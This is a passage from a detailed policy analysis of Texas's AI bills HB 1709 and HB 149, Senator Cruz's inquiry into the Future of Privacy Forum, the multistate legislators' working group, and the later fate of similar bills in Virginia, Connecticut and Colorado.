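Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was not satisfied, and on 7 April he sent Polonetsky a letter asking how far the grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy had influenced FPF's work in the states (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). The committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, was much more definite. In it, Cruz's office called FPF "a key player" in the creation of the Texas bill and stated as fact that FPF had used federal money to advocate for state AI laws. The letter does not contain the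 "key player" claim. The closest it comes is a footnote that lists HB 1709 with the Colorado and Virginia texts as laws "developed with FPF's assistance" but cites nothing to support this for Texas.

The press release also claimed that the original bill required approval testing before anyone could use an AI system. HB 1709 required companies to assess and document high-risk systems, but it did not make them wait for a regulator's approval.

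Cruz had better evidence that FPF had changed how it described its grants. In February 2024, FPF announced them under a headline about advancing the White House executive order on AI. After President Trump revoked that order, FPF changed the headline to refer to privacy-enhancing technologies and removed references to equity. This suggests FPF wanted to distance itself from Biden's policies. But the National Science Foundation award was for a research network on "privacy preserving data sharing and analytics", which fits Polonetsky's description. Neither headline connects the money to state legislation.

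Cruz asked for a list of the staff who had worked on the grants and a list of the staff who had worked with the multistate group. The lists could have helped test the accusation, because if the same people were on both, he could have asked who paid for their hours. The letter and press release cite no payment or email that links a grant to the group.

Maroney also defended FPF, saying in Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025) that it had been "purely providing administrative support" and calling the attacks on a bipartisan process a shame. FPF did somewhat more, since it helped find the speakers and its staff published analyses of the bills, but neither amounts to writing the bills.

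### Capriglione's account of the drafting

Capriglione has described a process centred on Texas. When he released the October draft, he said more than 300 industry experts and others had contributed to it over several months, according to Pluribus News. The figure is his own and does not show whose suggestions he accepted. Wide consultation also does not rule out borrowing, since long passages of the bill match Colorado's.

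At a Texas Public Policy Foundation event in November 2024, Capriglione said it was hard to write a bill that everyone liked because people's "red lines" sometimes contradicted each other. The Dallas Express reported that he also told the audience he was still drafting the bill and wanted to create a model for other Republican states. By the time he filed it in December, he wanted it to be a "blueprint" for other states and nations, according to a press release quoted by Texas Scorecard.

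Polonetsky cited a later event at the Foundation, where Capriglione described local hearings and extensive consultation in Texas. This was probably the panel with Capriglione and the Texas senator Charles Schwertner that the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The Digital Frontier* lists.

The Foundation's statements support part of this account. Texas Public Policy Foundation's *State AI Policy Preemption* (2025) described a process lasting several years, with input from hundreds of people in industry and government. By then, however, the Foundation was praising the rewritten bill, HB 149. Its staff had discussed AI legislation with Capriglione before he filed HB 1709, but it was Polonetsky who said they had worked with him on crafting that bill, and he had an obvious reason to stress its conservative origins.

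In February 2023, Capriglione introduced a privacy bill that closely followed Virginia's privacy law but changed the definition of personal data and the range of companies covered, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, reproduced in *Texas State Representative Introduces Comprehensive State Privacy Bill Draft* (Dissent, 2023). He had therefore adapted another state's law for Texas before HB 1709, which seems to do the same with Colorado's act.

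### How similar bills can form a patchwork

The critics complained that the bills were nearly identical and that they would create a patchwork. Ball made both points in one essay, calling the bills very similar and writing that they "vary considerably between states". The complaints are compatible because the bills shared a structure but differed in the details that determine who must comply.

Suppose a company sells hiring software in Colorado, Texas and Virginia, and employers give its score 30% of the weight in their decisions. All three texts attach similar duties to high-risk systems, so the company could reuse most of its paperwork. But each text defines a "substantial factor" differently, so the same product could be high-risk in Colorado and unregulated in the other two states.

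The company could avoid running three tests by treating the software as high-risk everywhere. This works when one state's rule is stricter than another's, though it creates some unnecessary paperwork. It does not help when states differ on who is covered or who can enforce the law. In Texas, a firm that only resells the software would have had its own duties as a distributor, and Ball noted that New Mexico's bill would have let individuals sue.

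Some conflicts come from outside the AI bills. Maroney told Privacy Daily that strict limits on collecting personal data are "at odds" with testing for bias, since a company may need to know applicants' race or age to find out whether its software discriminates. Even identical AI bills would leave that problem in place if the states' privacy laws differed.

Whether coordination makes a patchwork better or worse depends on what states would have done without it. Maroney and FPF assumed that states would legislate anyway, in which case shared definitions reduce the differences between their laws. The privacy laws give this argument some support. Communications Daily's *Industry Praises Texas Privacy Bill's Interoperability at Hearing* (2023) reports that a Microsoft executive praised Capriglione's privacy bill at a 2023 hearing for its close similarity to the laws in Virginia, Connecticut and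 Colorado.

The critics compared the bills with having no such state laws. By that comparison, a ready-made text adds to the burden by making it easier for more states to legislate, even if each new law closely resembles the last. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* (2026) makes this argument and includes Texas among the states that pushed Colorado's model. Ball had counted four such bills from committee members in 2024 and twelve states with similar proposals by February 2025. The group may have contributed to that increase, but the count alone cannot show how much, because public interest in AI was also rising and Congress had not acted.

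Coordination can make state laws more alike while also increasing their number. Ten similar laws may still cost a national company more than three very different ones.

The critics objected mostly to what the bills contained and did not mind copying as such. In the same article that warned of contagion, R Street recommended that states use model bills from ALEC, a conservative organisation that writes them for state legislators. The Texas Public Policy Foundation wanted other states to follow Texas and asked Congress to block California's approach without displacing the Texas one.

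Capriglione's plan for a Republican model could have widened the patchwork by giving states two templates to choose from. State privacy law split this way in 2021, when Virginia adopted one framework and Colorado another. After Texas lawmakers passed the rewritten bill, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* described an even sharper split on AI, in which the Texas bill used much of the same "lingo" as Colorado's law but imposed drastically different obligations.

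## What became of the bills, the group and Capriglione's position

Capriglione filed HB 149 on 14 March 2025, seventeen days after FPF left the working group. The new bill kept the title of HB 1709 but dropped its rules on high-risk AI. By the end of May 2026, the related bills in Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado had also failed or lost their central duty, so none of the four states had the kind of law the multistate framework proposed.

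### How HB 149 replaced HB 1709

HB 1709 attached most of its duties to high-risk systems and consequential decisions. HB 149 defined neither term and dropped the duty of reasonable care, the High-Risk Report, the risk management policies and the impact assessments. The final act also has no workforce grants or exemption for small businesses. A start-up that HB 1709 would have exempted therefore has to comply with HB 149, although the act requires much less of any company.

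The bill as filed shows signs of hasty cutting. It defines "personal data" twice, skips several section numbers, and defines "sensitive personal attribute", a term that none of its bans uses. It kept one protection from HB 1709, the right of consumers to appeal an AI system's decision that harmed their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights, and to demand an explanation. The substitute text, which a House committee approved less than three weeks later, on 2 April, dropped that protection and expressly ruled out private lawsuits.

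The act that the Texas Legislature finally passed has four main bans that apply to private companies as well as government:

- AI that intentionally aims to incite self-harm, violence or other crime
- AI whose sole intended purpose is to impair constitutional rights
- AI developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class
- AI whose sole intended purpose is to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, along with chatbots intentionally built to imitate a child in sexual conversations

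The bans on social scoring and on identifying people from biometric data now apply only to government bodies, whereas HB 1709 had applied them to companies too.

All four general bans depend on the developer's or deployer's intent. The act adds that disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. Ball had expected courts to allow disparate impact claims under HB 1709, and the rewrite largely ruled them out. The bill's stated purpose was broader than its text. According to the statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), witnesses had warned legislators about AI systems that might "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, which a ban on intentional discrimination does not address.

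In the earlier hiring example, the employer could rank its 1,000 applicants without an impact assessment, a notice or an appeal, and the vendor would not have to give it any documentation. Even if rejected applicants showed that the program ranked older people lower, the state would still have to prove that the vendor or the employer intended to discriminate.

Government agencies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. The sandbox remained nearly unchanged. The AI council shrank from ten members to seven and moved from the governor's office to the Department of Information Resources. It also lost the power to make binding rules, a power Ball had attacked.

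The attorney general still enforces the law, but a company now has 60 days to fix a violation, up from 30, and the fine for failing to do so is $10,000 to $12,000, down from $50,000 to $100,000. Fines for violations that cannot be fixed can still reach $200,000. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, predicted many investigations and few penalties, because the attorney general can demand documents from a company after a single unverified complaint. Complaints must come through a website that the attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to set up, so this power may have been unusable for the law's first eight months.

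The act contains a leftover from HB 1709. It presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care.

Although HB 149 abandoned the shared duties, the final act defines AI using the OECD-style wording common in other states. The bill had originally kept HB 1709's unusual definition.

A separate 2025 law on government AI, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, keeps more of the common vocabulary. It requires an assessment of "heightened scrutiny" systems, meaning those intended to make a consequential decision or to be a controlling factor in one. It also contains the same four exclusions that Ball had traced from the EU AI Act to Virginia's bill, including one for systems that perform a narrow procedural task. But the law counts only decisions about access to a government service as consequential, so it does not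 cover a state agency's own hiring.

### Capriglione's reasons and Brennen's reading

The House approved HB 149 by 146 to 3 on 23 April, and the Senate approved it by 31 to 0 a month later. The House then accepted the Senate's changes by 121 to 17. LegiScan's *TX HB149* lists eight Republican and four Democratic sponsors. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June without much enthusiasm. In a message filed with the Texas Legislature's act, he wrote that he was signing because it was unclear what federal law would eventually be. He added that if Congress stopped states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell agencies to protect the state's federal funding.

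Capriglione told IAPP that Colorado's law seeks to regulate high-risk uses of AI, while the Texas law aims to prevent and respond to harm from misuse. He said he had not wanted to overburden companies and had listened to industry. The contrast is accurate for HB 149 but not for HB 1709, which would have regulated high-risk uses in much the same way as Colorado's law.

An example he gave in the same interview fits the new law poorly. He said an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denied cover to 5,000 homeowners could be liable for each denial. At the minimum fine for a violation that cannot be fixed, the total would be $400 million. But HB 149 prohibits intentional discrimination, not mistaken denials, and that ban exempts insurers already subject to insurance rules on unfair discrimination.

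Scott Babwah Brennen, who publishes annual reports on state technology policy, described the rewrite as a retreat in an interview with Lima-Strong (2025), *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate*. He said Capriglione had introduced "basically a version" of the working group's bill, more or less aligned with Colorado's, then rewrote it to focus on government after pushback from his own party and many civil society groups. TCAI, an advocacy group for AI transparency, instead blamed pressure from the technology industry and free-market groups in *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). The two accounts overlap, since free-market think tanks are also civil society groups, and Capriglione's remark about listening to industry somewhat supports TCAI's account.

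Brennen's description of the first bill, HB 1709, is reasonable shorthand, although the bill and the multistate framework were separate texts. Brennen understates how much of HB 149 still applies to companies. Most of its affirmative duties fall on government, but its main prohibitions cover anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas.

The dates rule out some explanations for the rewrite. Virginia's governor vetoed that state's bill ten days after Capriglione filed HB 149, and Cruz sent his letter to FPF two weeks after that. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to IAPP that Texas might have scaled back the law to persuade Congress not to block state AI laws completely, but a U.S. House committee took up the moratorium only in May, two months after the high-risk duties were removed. FPF's withdrawal and the criticism from Ball, Chau and others came before the rewrite, but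 Capriglione has not publicly connected either to his decision.

The rewrite also failed to satisfy some critics of the first bill. The Texas Public Policy Foundation praised it, but Texas Policy Research recommended voting against it unless it was substantially amended, a position the group recalled in *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*. Its objections included the cost to taxpayers and the growth of the regulatory state.

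### Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado

Of the high-risk bills introduced in 2025, Virginia's HB 2094 got the furthest. The legislature passed Maldonado's bill on 20 February, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. Observers had considered it friendlier to business than Colorado's act, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia Governor Vetoes AI Bill Targeting Algorithmic Discrimination*. In his veto message, quoted in the National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act*, Youngkin objected to a "rigid framework" that would burden small firms without legal departments. He also thought existing discrimination and privacy laws already protected consumers. He objected to the whole approach, which the bill's narrower threshold for high-risk systems did not change.

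In Connecticut, Maroney's SB 2 failed again in 2025. That September he said that even Democratic states might turn to industry-specific rules or to transparency alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* (2025). Maldonado was considering a similar change. Maroney now emphasised a person's right to know when AI is helping to make an important decision about them. That right was one of the three beliefs in the open letter he and Capriglione signed in December 2024, and it was the easiest to enact without the rest of the high-risk framework.

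Connecticut enacted SB 5 in 2026. Maroney's committee approved the bill in April under the title *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Governor Lamont, who had opposed the 2024 bill, signed the final version in the last week of May. The law has 39 sections, and *SB 5 in Five* (Future of Privacy Forum) lists companion chatbots, social media, whistleblowers at leading AI companies and notices of AI-related layoffs among its subjects. Its rules on AI in employment apply to systems deployed from October 2027. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) explain that these rules require disclosure but no risk assessments or internal governance, and that the law does not address algorithmic discrimination. The law therefore omits the main duty in Maroney's original bill.

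Colorado's act never took effect in its original form. Governor Jared Polis and other state leaders called for a delay in May 2025, and in August legislators postponed the act to June 2026. They also considered replacing it with an "AI Sunshine Act", which would have required companies to tell a rejected person up to 20 factors the AI had used. The technology industry objected, partly because developers would have shared liability for discrimination with the companies using their tools. Representative Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor of the 2024 act, told Bloomberg Government that transparency without liability would leave a rejected applicant with no recourse. In May 2026 Colorado passed SB 189, which shifted the law from a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination towards transparency.

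Connecticut and Colorado have ended up with a similar general approach, but Connecticut's law is narrower, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. Disclosure rules can also vary widely. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers that use AI in employment decisions to tell workers, but it does not specify what the notice should contain.

The four states' rules now differ more than their bills did in January 2025. At that time, a vendor of hiring software could have planned one impact assessment and adapted it for each state. Now Colorado and Connecticut regulate disclosure, Texas prohibits intentional discrimination, and Virginia has no equivalent law. The vendor probably has less paperwork because the most demanding requirements are gone, but it can reuse less of that paperwork from state to state.

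The split also follows party lines more closely than before. Brennen said bills on algorithmic discrimination once had some bipartisan support but had since collapsed outside Democratic states. He suspected that the word "discrimination" had come to suggest "woke ideology" to Republicans.

### The moratorium and the working group

The working group continued for at least a few months after FPF withdrew. In May 2025 Republicans in the US House proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and members of the group began preparing an open letter against it. Senator Hester of Maryland told Privacy Daily that she was approaching Republicans who had signed the December letter, including Capriglione. She did not say whether any had agreed, and it is not clear whether the open letter ever appeared.

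StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports that more than 260 state legislators sent Congress a much larger letter in June, in a campaign led by another organisation, the AI policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation. Congress dropped the moratorium after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it.

Capriglione publicly opposed the moratorium, whether or not he signed anything with the group. On 3 June, Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) named him and Maldonado among legislators from Texas, Virginia and Utah who were fighting it. He told IAPP that the proposals were too vague and too prescriptive, could stop cities from approving data centres, and would lead to "thousands of court cases". He also doubted that Congress would soon pass adequate protections for Texans.

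Capriglione had a practical reason to object to the moratorium, since Brown thought no version of HB 149 could have survived it. His objection was to Congress overriding the states and did not extend to local government, as HB 149 overrides any AI rules that Texas cities and counties adopt.

### Princeton's State AI Policy Forum

On 26 September 2025 Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) held the first meeting of its State AI Policy Forum for state legislators and their staff. Accounts differ on whether the forum was the working group under a new host. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, wrote that CITP had "assumed convening duties" after FPF left. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* described the forum as a new multistate group that would give legislators a fresh start.

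CITP's own announcement supports Pluribus News's account. In *The State AI Policy Forum*, Kshirsagar (2025) called the forum "inaugural" and did not mention the working group or FPF. Both bodies have a steering committee of legislators and use the Chatham House Rule. However, any state legislator could join the working group, but the forum is by invitation only. CITP was also recruiting a council of academics to advise the forum. Kshirsagar wrote that the forum would focus on building knowledge "rather than outcomes".

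The forum is best described as a new body that took over some of the working group's functions. Some of the same legislators may well have joined both. AI CERTs wrote that Maroney leads a steering committee but did not make clear whose, and it dated the first meeting a day earlier than CITP did, so it is weak evidence that the forum formally succeeded the working group. Capriglione's participation is not established. Kshirsagar named no legislators, and members of the old committee did not automatically get seats on the new one.

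### Capriglione's later statements

The dispute over federal preemption returned that autumn. On 20 November 2025 the president and president-elect of the National Conference of State Legislatures issued a statement opposing federal efforts to override state AI laws and calling for "partnership, not preemption", according to MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation* (2025). Capriglione had been a vice chair of the conference's AI task force.

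In December President Trump ordered federal agencies to push back against what his administration called excessive state regulation, and officials began drawing up a list of "onerous" state laws. Capriglione, who did not seek re-election in 2026, told Bloomberg Government in March that his own law, HB 149, was "well within the intent of the White House's framework" (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026). This is consistent with his opposition to the moratorium, which would have blocked state laws whether or not the White House approved of them.

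In the same interview, he said Republican and Democratic states differ over whether to regulate what AI "could theoretically do" or prohibit things that nobody wants it to do. He said Texas had found prohibition more effective. HB 1709, which he had filed fifteen months earlier, proposed both, with six banned uses and duties to assess and reduce risks before any harm occurred.
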